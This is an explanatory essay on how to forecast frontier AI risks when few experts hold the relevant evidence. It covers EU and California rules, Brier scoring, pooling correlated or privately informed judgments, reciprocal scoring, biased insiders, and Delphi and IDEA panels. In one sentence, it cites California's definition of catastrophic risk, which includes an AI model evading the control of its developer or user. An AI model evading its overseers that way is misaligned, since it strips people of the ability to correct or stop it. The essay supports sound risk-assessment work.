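# Forecasting frontier AI risks when few experts are informed

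## Who is informed about frontier AI risk, and what a forecast must state

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, most of them large language models from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some forecasts about these models concern capability, such as whether, by a stated date, any model will be able to break into a company's network unaided. Others concern the harm a model would add, which specialists call uplift, such as how much more likely a criminal group is to succeed with the model than without it. Others concern catastrophe, such as the chance that AI contributes to a mass-casualty attack within ten years. A person can be well placed to make one kind of forecast but not another, since an engineer who knows what next year's model will do, for example, may know nothing about criminal groups.

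Governments have begun to require such estimates from developers. In the European Union, companies can comply with part of the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, signatories commit to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each "systemic risk" from their most advanced models, and to estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk tier. They may give the date as a range or probability distribution and draw on forecasts pooled with other companies. But the harm estimate may be as vague as "moderate", and the methods need only be "state of the art". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

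California's *SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act does not prescribe how to make these assessments or set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

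### What public data leave open

Published results from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test a model, can show that the model has a capability. They don't give the probability that someone will use that capability to do harm, or measure how much damage would result.

A risk model is a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. Where an attacker must complete every step, Murray and colleagues multiply the step probabilities together. If an attack has four steps, with chances of success of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%, the whole attack succeeds 3.6% of the time. An AI model that raises the first step from 90% to 100% raises the total only to 4%, while one that raises the last step from 10% to 20% doubles the total to 7.2%. Because the same ten-point improvement can have such different effects, somebody has to judge which step a benchmark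 score bears on and how much it should change that step's probability.

Cybersecurity specialists can consult decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, but people who assess biological risk have no comparable record of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives this contrast as a reason to rely on expert panels for biological risk. Even in cybersecurity, vulnerability trackers typically do not record whether AI played a part, according to Jackson and colleagues. They also expect that once most attackers use AI for something, few attacks without it will remain for comparison, so researchers may have to measure uplift in trials with recruited participants.

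An actuary can test a flood model against flood records, but analysts cannot test forecasts of AI catastrophes this way. The catastrophes that worry regulators have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of forecasting. Analysts therefore rely on expert judgment. Jackson and colleagues regard this partly as compensation for poor tests, and they warn against relying on it too heavily, since experts with no data to start from struggle to give informed answers. Their warning seems right, and it implies that the quality of a judgment depends a good deal on what data the expert has been able to see.

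### Why the informed pool is small

The informed pool for a question is the people whose knowledge bears directly on it, rather than everyone willing to forecast it. For frontier AI, this pool is small because the expertise is rare, much of the evidence is confidential, and many people with both work for a company with a stake in the answer.

Judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen requires understanding both laboratory work and what language models can and cannot do. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants said that experts in the risk domains are scarce, and that those who also know enough about AI development are "even more rare" but necessary for meaningful estimates. These are impressions from one workshop, not a count of experts, and Jackson and colleagues expect a working understanding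 of AI to spread.

It does fit what Murray and colleagues met when they built risk models of cyber attacks. Completing a single model took up to a month of part-time work from experts with "a rare combination of expertise". The arithmetic explains why. A model often has tens of parameters, and the experts estimate most of them at about five levels of AI capability, so thirty parameters can mean 150 estimates per person, in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues suspect that still fewer people combine AI with biology than combine it with cybersecurity. (Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, both of the non-profit SaferAI, are authors of both papers, so the two are not quite independent witnesses.)

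Confidentiality narrows the pool further. Private information is evidence that only some forecasters have, such as a company's unreleased test results, and very few employers have any. The chairs who drafted the European chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its systemic-risk rules. Outside evaluators see some of what these companies know, but many work through public interfaces or early access that rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internal test results as "highly limited".

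Model releases may not close the information gap between AI companies and outside forecasters. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the matter expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. By November 2026, employees were already worried about unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. A forecaster who followed only published benchmarks that month was judging the frontier from less advanced models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies narrow the gap by reporting the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models,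 with redactions or secure audits for the sensitive parts.

Informed people may also have a stake in what they forecast. Jackson and colleagues describe strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to present the risks of their systems as low. They add that, without legal protection, people who know of a risk may have good reason not to disclose it before a fix exists. Capability forecasts can be biased upward instead, since some of the interviewed AI researchers described a culture of boasting about capabilities. An employee might therefore overestimate what a model will be able to do and underestimate the chance that it will hurt anyone. Outsiders have biases too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, cautions that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

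The right remedy depends on which of these obstacles an organiser faces. Pairing a virologist with a machine-learning engineer can make up for rare expertise, but it doesn't help if neither has seen the test results. Showing everyone the results doesn't remove an employee's interest in how the answer looks. People with private information often have a stake in the answer too, so an organiser who excludes interested parties will also lose much of the evidence.

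### What a question must state

Even a perfectly informed and impartial expert cannot give a useful probability for a vague event. A forecasting question needs a date, a threshold, and a way to settle it afterwards.

A forecast must state a date because a 30% chance of a catastrophe within one year is a very different claim from a 30% chance within ten years. If the yearly chance stayed at 30%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 97%.

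A forecast must state its threshold precisely. Murray and colleagues observe that predictions using words like "significantly" are much harder to falsify than predictions of, say, a tenfold rise in annual damages. They define capability with similar care, so experts who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same model. When they ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest a model can do, they mean that the model solves that task more than nine times out of ten, also solves easier ones, and mostly fails at harder ones.

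Forecasters can use the threshold for catastrophe in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition and a deadline, such as "before 1 January 2030", make up most of a forecasting question.

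Two honest investigators could disagree about whether a model "materially contributed" to an attack, so a forecasting question that uses the phrase should name who will judge the outcome and what evidence they will use. Confidentiality makes this harder. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A public forecasting question that depended on them might never be resolved.

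The organiser must also say whether unreleased models count. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability has a 60% chance of existing within a year and, if it exists, a 50% chance of being public by then. The forecaster should answer 60% if unreleased models count and 30% if they don't. Forecasters who agree about AI can therefore appear to disagree deeply because they read the question differently.

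### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so a single outcome seldom refutes a forecast, and a forecaster has to be judged on many questions.

Suppose ten of twenty events happen. Anna gives every event a 50% chance. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but they don't help anyone tell which ten to expect. Ben says 80% for ten of the events, of which eight happen, and 20% for the other ten, of which two happen. He is as well calibrated as Anna but far more informative, because his probabilities are further from 50% and separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 95% and 5%. Her probabilities are even further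 from 50%, but they are overconfident, because the events in her two groups happen 80% and 20% of the time. When experts estimate a quantity instead of the probability of an event, informativeness means narrow ranges.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it puts both virtues on one scale. The best known is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

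Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Anna scores 0.25, which is what anyone gets by always saying 50%. Ben gets 0.04 for each of the sixteen events where he leaned the right way and 0.64 for each of the other four, for an average of 0.16. Carla averages about 0.18. Her overconfidence makes her score worse than Ben's, though it is still well below Anna's.

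Under the squared form, where lower scores are better, a person who believes the probability is b but states p has an expected score of b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The stated probability doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals b, so people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. An employee who believes 60% but states 30% can expect a score 0.09 worse than if they had stated 60%. That penalty may not matter much to an employee who could lose a salary or breach confidentiality by answering honestly.

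It is also hard to judge forecasters on a small number of questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times will see exactly eight of the events happen only about 30% of the time. With so few questions, chance alone will make some forecasters look better or worse than they are, and a small pool of informed people rarely has time to answer the hundreds of questions that would reduce this problem.

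### Five people and one question

Suppose an organiser has written a good question about whether any model, released or not, will have a stated capability within a year. It has a fixed test and a named referee. Of the five people who answer, two work at company A, one works at company B, and two are outside evaluators.

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score if the capability exists | Brier score if it does not |
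|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first employee | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Company A, second employee | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Company B, employee | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| First outside evaluator | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Second outside evaluator | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Plain average of the five | 36% | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The organiser needs a number now, but the outcome that could be used to rank the five experts won't be known until the end of the year. Even then, a single outcome can only rank them in one order or its exact reverse. Weighting the five experts equally gives 36%, and any other answer would need a justification.

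The two employees of company A may have seen an internal result that the others have not. If that result is decisive, the best estimate is near their own average of 57.5%. They may also have discussed the same result with each other, in which case their answers are closer to one opinion than two, and counting the pair once gives an overall average of about 31%. Or they may be repeating their company's optimism about its own product, in which case the organiser should leave out their answers and average the other three, which gives about 22%.

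Each of these adjustments assumes something about the five people, and the organiser can't tell from their percentages alone which assumption is right. To choose, the organiser has to learn more by testing them on questions with known answers, having them exchange reasons and estimate again, or letting them bet.

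## How to combine a few judgments that rest on shared or private evidence

Whichever method the organiser of the five-person panel chooses, someone has to combine the experts' answers into one number. The right number depends on how likely the experts are to make the same mistakes and whether they have seen the same evidence.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Dependence is the tendency of experts to make the same errors because they share evidence, training or employer. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, such as the number of months until a model passes some test. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ² (the average squared error). Any two experts' errors have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the experts' plain average is then the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances,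 each equal to ρσ², divided by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m experts with unrelated errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
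| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors correlate at 0.5, five experts provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 2.0, so the other ninety-five add very little. Three experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide slightly more information than the hundred. The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* by Clemen and Winkler (1985), who focused on jointly normal errors and called the limits on the equivalent number of independent experts "remarkably low".

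*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts' judgments from earlier studies: 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At 0.60, the thirteen people at *Time* would count as about 1.6 independent forecasters. But two people who forecast the same rising quantity will give correlated forecasts even if their errors are unrelated, so these figures can overstate how closely experts' errors are correlated. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) measures errors more directly, using 40 panels of at least ten experts and recording where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty. The average correlation between experts was 0.39, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of about 2.6 independent experts.

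The formula can help an organiser decide whom to recruit. Suppose a panel has two employees of one company, whose errors correlate at 0.8, and has room for one more person. A third employee with the same correlation would make the panel equivalent to 1.15 independent experts. An outsider whose errors correlate at only 0.2 with theirs would make it equivalent to 1.67. Even if the outsider is a worse forecaster, with 50% more error variance, the panel would still be equivalent to about 1.5. Broomell and Budescu credit the psychologist Robin Hogarth with the point that a new expert who lowers the average correlation can be worth more than a better expert who doesn't.

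The formula's assumptions may not hold. If everyone on the panel is too optimistic by six months, the errors don't average zero, and adding experts won't remove that bias. Experts also differ in accuracy, which is why they are weighted by their answers to test questions. Finally, the errors must have a stable variance, and Cooke doubts that experts' errors do. Some estimates in the 40 panels were wrong by such large factors that the average error kept growing as more estimates came in, and larger panels had, if anything, slightly larger percentage errors.

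Much of that damage came from averaging best guesses. Across 49 panels, the average of the experts' best guesses had a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. When analysts instead combined the experts' probability distributions with equal weights and took the median, the mean error was 3.8 times the true value. For quantities that could span several orders of magnitude, such as the damage from a cyberattack, an organiser should therefore ask for ranges as well as a single number.

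### Two insiders who both say 25%

Correlated errors make a panel less informative than it looks. Private evidence can have the opposite effect, because the members' combined evidence may justify a stronger conclusion than any of them could justify alone.

Suppose published evidence alone would lead anyone to give an event a 10% chance, called the prior. Two insiders then each see a confidential test result that triples the odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The odds start at 1 to 9, so each insider arrives at 3 to 9, or 25%.

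If both saw the same result, the right pooled answer is also 25%. If they saw two independent results, a person who knew both would triple the odds twice, to 9 to 9, and say 50%. The average is 25% in either case. (Independent means that, once you know whether the event will happen, one result tells you nothing more about the other. Two tests that rely on the same faulty grader would not qualify.)

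The same calculation covers the cases in between:

Pooled odds = prior odds × rᵏ

Here r is the factor by which each insider's evidence multiplies the odds, and k is the amount of distinct evidence the insiders have between them, ranging from 1 if they all saw the same evidence to the number of insiders if none of it overlaps. If two insiders have half their evidence in common, k is 1.5 and the combined probability is 37%.

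*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a similar example with coin flips and concludes that one cannot tell from the forecasts alone which answer is right. The organiser therefore has to make an assumption about how much the evidence overlaps. At AI companies, the organiser may be able to ask about this, since two employees can often say whether they are relying on the same test without disclosing the result.

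### When to push an average away from the prior

Moving a pooled forecast further out than the average is called extremizing. It tends to help because each expert's forecast already includes the prior, so an average of two forecasts counts the prior twice and stays too close to it (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*). Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a stronger result, that when forecasts differ, a weighted average of two or more of them is never the best use of the experts' evidence.

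*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason to move an average forecast away from 50%, one that doesn't depend on private evidence. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but might be fifty points too low, so random mistakes pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids that problem, but it doesn't correct for forecasters who stay closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. If many people say 60% and each has a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

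Baron and colleagues correct for both with a formula that pushes the average p towards whichever end of the scale is nearer:

Adjusted forecast = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

The strength of the push depends on a, which is 2.5 in the paper's example. The formula suits questions where the prior is near 50%. It turns the two insiders' average of 25% into 6%, when the right answer is 25% or 50%. It lowers the forecast even though both insiders had seen evidence that *raised* the probability. Lichtendahl and colleagues instead define extremizing as a move away from the prior, not away from 50%. Their example is Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast. Most questions about AI catastrophes also have low priors, so an organiser who borrows an extremizing formula from a geopolitical tournament could easily push the forecasts in the wrong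 direction.

How far to extremize an average forecast, or push it toward 0 or 1, depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, each forecaster sees part of a common pool of evidence. The average needs a larger push when there are more forecasters, when together they have seen more of the pool, and when they have seen different parts of it. If the forecasters work closely together, their average needs little or no push. This fits the record of superforecasters, generalists selected for their results in forecasting tournaments. Their team averages often needed hardly any extremizing because the members had already pooled what they knew.

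Satopää and colleagues also tried the model on 44 superforecasters' predictions of 123 world events. Plain averaging had a Brier score of 0.132, and their method scored 0.123 without being tuned on past results. This is a modest improvement on a single set of questions, and every event had at least 17 forecasts. Five forecasts would provide much less data for estimating the overlap.

An organiser has two clear reasons to hold back from extremizing. The experts may already be overconfident, and Baron and colleagues found data where the best adjustment made forecasts *less* extreme. The experts may also share evidence that the organiser hasn't seen, which reduces how much extremizing is appropriate and, as Lichtendahl and colleagues show, can make the opposite adjustment the right one. If the organiser doesn't know how much the experts' evidence overlaps, moderate extremizing may still be sensible.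 *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that, when the prior is known and experts' evidence is substitutable (roughly, each piece is worth less to someone who has the others), moving the average away from the prior gives a better worst-case guarantee than leaving it alone.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

An organiser can average the experts' probabilities (linear pooling), or average the logarithms of their odds and convert the result back into a probability (log-odds pooling). The panel in the previous section gave probabilities of 60%, 55%, 30%, 20% and 15%. Linear pooling combines these into 36% and log-odds pooling into 34%, a difference too small to worry about.

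The choice between linear and log-odds pooling matters more when some forecasts are very small. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, the linear pool is about 5% and the log-odds pool is about 1%. The linear pool can never fall below half of the higher forecast, however low the other is. With log-odds, a single forecast of zero makes the pool zero. Satopää and colleagues had to replace forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999 before they could use log-odds. Log-odds pooling then scored 0.128 on the superforecasters' questions, slightly better than linear pooling's 0.132. That is a weak reason to prefer log-odds for ordinary questions. For rare catastrophes, the choice depends on how much to trust the expert who gave the tiny number, and an organiser should report both pools if they differ much.

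Neither method uses the prior, which matters far more on the five-person panel than the choice of method. Suppose the two employees of company A have seen the same result and everyone else's private evidence is independent. We can then count company A once, using the average of its employees' log-odds, and multiply the prior odds by the ratio of each source's odds to the prior odds. If published evidence supports a prior of 20%, the pooled forecast is 62%. If it supports 40%, the same five answers give 8%, because the low forecasts from company B and the outside evaluators now imply that these people have seen strong evidence against the capability.

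These figures are too extreme to use, since real evidence is rarely so separate. But they show why an organiser should not extremize without a prior that the experts accept. The organiser could get one by asking each expert what probability they would give from published evidence alone and what probability they give now. The difference indicates how much private evidence the expert thinks they have.

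### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes only a few people on a panel know the answer, and the organiser can't tell who they are. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking everyone for their own answer and for a guess about how the others will answer. The organiser then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

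The paper's example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's famous big city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. The actual majority for yes is smaller than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

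To see why this should work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were, so yes wins the vote either way. People who know these two figures but not which case they are in will predict a share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is lower than almost any such prediction and so indicates that the answer is no. Asking people how confident they are would not reveal this, because in the actual data the people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right.

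Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art questions are the closest to forecasting a rare event. Professionals knew that most works are cheap, so they hesitated to call any particular one expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of judging a $100,000 work correctly, but the majority of professionals judged such works correctly only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from a half to about a quarter.

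The rule needs enough informed people to shift the vote noticeably, so it is less promising than it looks for a panel where only one or two people have seen an alarming test result. Suppose nineteen of twenty respondents know nothing and say yes, while one insider correctly says no and predicts that 90% will say yes. The actual yes vote is 95%. If the other nineteen predict 97% on average, the mean prediction is 96.7%, and the rule picks the insider's answer. If they predict 95%, the mean is 94.8%, and the rule picks the wrong answer. The result therefore depends on a two-point difference in the guesses of people who know nothing about the subject. The rule also can't help if nobody on the panel has the evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that it can do no better than the information its respondents have, and that it is less reliable in small samples.

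In a five-person panel, each vote also changes an answer's share by twenty percentage points, and a respondent can help an answer win by understating how many people they expect to choose it. The rule selects an answer instead of producing a probability. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the best answer to "will it happen?" is no, which is of little use to a regulator. An organiser could instead ask whether the evidence supports a risk above 5%, but would still need a fair number of informed people to answer.

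### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check in time

Scoring rules compare forecasts with outcomes, but outcomes come too late to reward anyone for forecasts about the next thirty years, and never come for forecasts about what would have happened under a different policy. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth does best by doing the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for questions about human extinction and similar disasters.

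Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after careful modelling. If they earn the prize only by agreeing, then once the others have settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one member will always do the careful modelling and expects careful people to reach the same answer.

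In an experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which would be resolved within a month. They told one group that its forecasts would be graded against the outcomes, a second that its forecasts would be graded against those of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and a third that its forecasts would not be graded. On a scale where lower is better and the ungraded group's mean is zero, the median score was −0.53 in the outcome group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the ungraded group. When the researchers graded each participant's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the outcome group (−0.51 against −0.61).

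So predicting a good panel can motivate people about as well as predicting the world, at least on questions where anybody can look up the evidence. But when insiders have private information, reciprocal scoring can reward them for leaving out the very information that makes them worth asking. Suppose an employee believes, from a confidential result, that an event has a 60% chance, but expects the other group to say 25%. Reciprocal scoring rewards the employee for saying 25%. Karger and colleagues concede this and mention a theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen that rewarding agreement draws out what the forecasters *all* know.

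Karger and colleagues' remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, a team of fifty will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster who knows it can safely use it. But a team of five will miss it 59% of the time, and an outsider's chance of finding a confidential test result is far below 10%. An organiser could put an employee of the same company on each team, but the two could then agree on a number beforehand, which Karger and colleagues list as another way to cheat. For a small informed pool, reciprocal scoring seems best suited to questions on which the members have already shared their evidence.

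### Forecasters who gain from the decision

Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids rewarding conformity, and a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, also rewards honesty. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) explains that if people start from the same prior, those with more information can expect better scores. However, these results assume that people care only about their score.

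Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. If the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall, he has a reason to predict rain. His forecast affects both his score and the mayor's decision, but the scoring rule doesn't account for his interest in the decision.

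The same thing could happen with a model release. Suppose a regulator will delay a release if an employee's forecast of some harm is 10% or more, and charges the employee a penalty for inaccuracy of $10,000 times the Brier score. The employee believes the risk is 20%. Saying just under 10% raises the expected penalty by only about $100, since 10,000 × (0.20 − 0.10)² = 100. If the release is worth $1,000 to the employee, they gain by lying, as they would at any belief from 10% up to about 41%. If the release is worth $1 million in shares, the regulator would have to raise the $10,000 to more than $100 million before an employee who believes the risk is 20% would do better by being honest.

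Putting the employee on a panel helps somewhat. With five equally weighted members, one person has to misreport by five times as much to move the average by the same amount, which makes a squared penalty 25 times as large. This protection is weaker if several members work for the same company and all want the release to go ahead.

Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes the expert report honestly only if it amounts to a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. In the example, the regulator would have to take back the $1,000 whenever the release went ahead, which requires knowing the employee's stake. If the regulator knows each possible gain to within a range $200 wide, the employee can still profit from lying, but by no more than $400. Keeping the decision threshold secret also reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Boutilier advises asking experts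 whose interests match the decision maker's or whose stakes are small.

Employees of frontier AI companies often fit neither description. Their stakes include shares whose value may depend on the release, as well as careers and friendships that are hard to value in money, so a regulator could not subtract these stakes accurately. Payment rules also would not correct an employee who is sincerely too optimistic, because a proper score rewards people for reporting what they believe, even if they are mistaken. Paying people by how well they bet doesn't remove the influence of outside stakes, since a trader with a large enough stake in a decision can afford to lose money moving the price.

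## How Delphi panels and small markets produce a forecast

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who estimate anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and estimate again. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Before the organiser takes a final number, panel members can learn from each other's reasons, while traders have to learn from the price.

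### The RAND exercise

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded to advise the US Air Force. Around 1951, RAND researchers Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, who answered anonymously by questionnaire. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

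RAND's report stayed secret for ten years. When Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the exercise publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, they gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The seven experts moved closer to a consensus, but we can't tell whether it was reliable because nobody ever found out how many bombs would have been enough. The Air Force, which flew long-range bombers, welcomed the report and the Navy rejected it, so the experts' agreement did not settle the question for people with a stake in the answer.

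### What anonymity, feedback and repeated rounds are for

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features of the procedure: anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary of the last round. These features are meant to fix faults that psychologists had found in ordinary meetings.

Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. The person who talks most tends to sway a meeting, and Dalkey notes that how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. On an AI panel, anonymity would also let a junior evaluator disagree with a company's chief scientist without confronting them in person. It works less well when few experts are informed, because on a panel of five, the others may recognise who wrote an answer that refers to an unusual test.

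Controlled feedback means the organiser decides what passes between the experts, usually a summary of the answers and some of the reasons for them. This cuts out what Dalkey calls noise, the part of a discussion that serves individual or group interests and doesn't help solve the problem. Repeated rounds let the experts use what they have learned. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of RAND's experiments, answers that were far apart in the first round moved closer together in later rounds.

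The experts don't have to agree, because their answers are summarized statistically, usually by the median. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are, which a negotiated answer doesn't guarantee. Dalkey admits that this is a weak guarantee. A group has at least as much relevant information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation, and the procedure has to bring out more of the information than the misinformation.

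*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi in which the experts fill in four questionnaires. After each round, the organiser finds the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their estimate. The members of the five-person panel gave estimates of 60%, 55%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The range runs from 20% to 55%, so the organiser would question the employee of company A who said 60% and the outside evaluator who said 15%.

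Questioning the people with extreme answers makes sense because they may know something the others don't. But if the employee's reason is a confidential test result, they can't give it. They must either stay at 60% without explaining why or move towards the group, and if they move, the panel loses the evidence it most needed. People with answers in the middle never have to explain them, even if they are guessing.

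### Agreement without new evidence

The main objection to Delphi is that experts may converge because they want to conform. Suppose each member of the five-person panel moves halfway towards the group's average of 36%. Their answers become 48%, 45.5%, 33%, 28% and 25.5%. The panel looks more certain because the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, from 45 points to 22.5. But the average is still 36%, so the forecast is no more accurate than before.

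Convergence improves the average only if the people with less evidence move further than those with more. If company A's two employees keep their forecasts and the other three panellists move halfway towards the employees' average of 57.5%, the panel's average rises to about 47%. This improves the forecast if the employees have seen a decisive result, but worsens it if they are only repeating their company's optimism. The organiser can't tell which has happened from the final spread of forecasts.

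A panel that shares evidence well may end up far from the middle of its first answers. If the two insiders in the previous section had seen independent test results, both would say 25% in the first round, but both should say 50% after exchanging those results. An organiser who accepted 25% because the experts already agreed would stop too soon.

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared Delphi with professional standards for questionnaires, sampling and experiments, and called it an "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". He accepted it as an informal way to generate ideas but wanted more rigorous questionnaires for everything else. Researchers have since run many controlled experiments on Delphi, so "scientifically unvalidated" is out of date. His complaint about loose procedure still applies, because an organiser can call almost any repeated survey a Delphi.

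### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure with much tighter instructions. Its letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and Murray and colleagues now use it for AI risk models. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

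1. The organiser recruits a varied group, ideally 10 to 20 people, and explains the procedure in an opening meeting. Anyone who can understand the questions is eligible, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well.
2. Each expert investigates the questions alone and sends in a private first estimate. Experts may consult anyone except the other participants.
3. An analyst corrects obvious slips, puts everyone's ranges on the same scale, and sends back graphs that label each estimate with a codename.
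4. A facilitator leads a discussion, in person or remotely. The experts compare evidence, question each other's reasoning, and check that they have all read the question the same way.
5. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these estimates mathematically.

The organiser holds back most background data until the experts have given a first estimate, because they might otherwise stay too close to any figure they saw. For AI, the organiser would ask for first estimates before circulating benchmark results, which also gives a record of how much each expert already knew.

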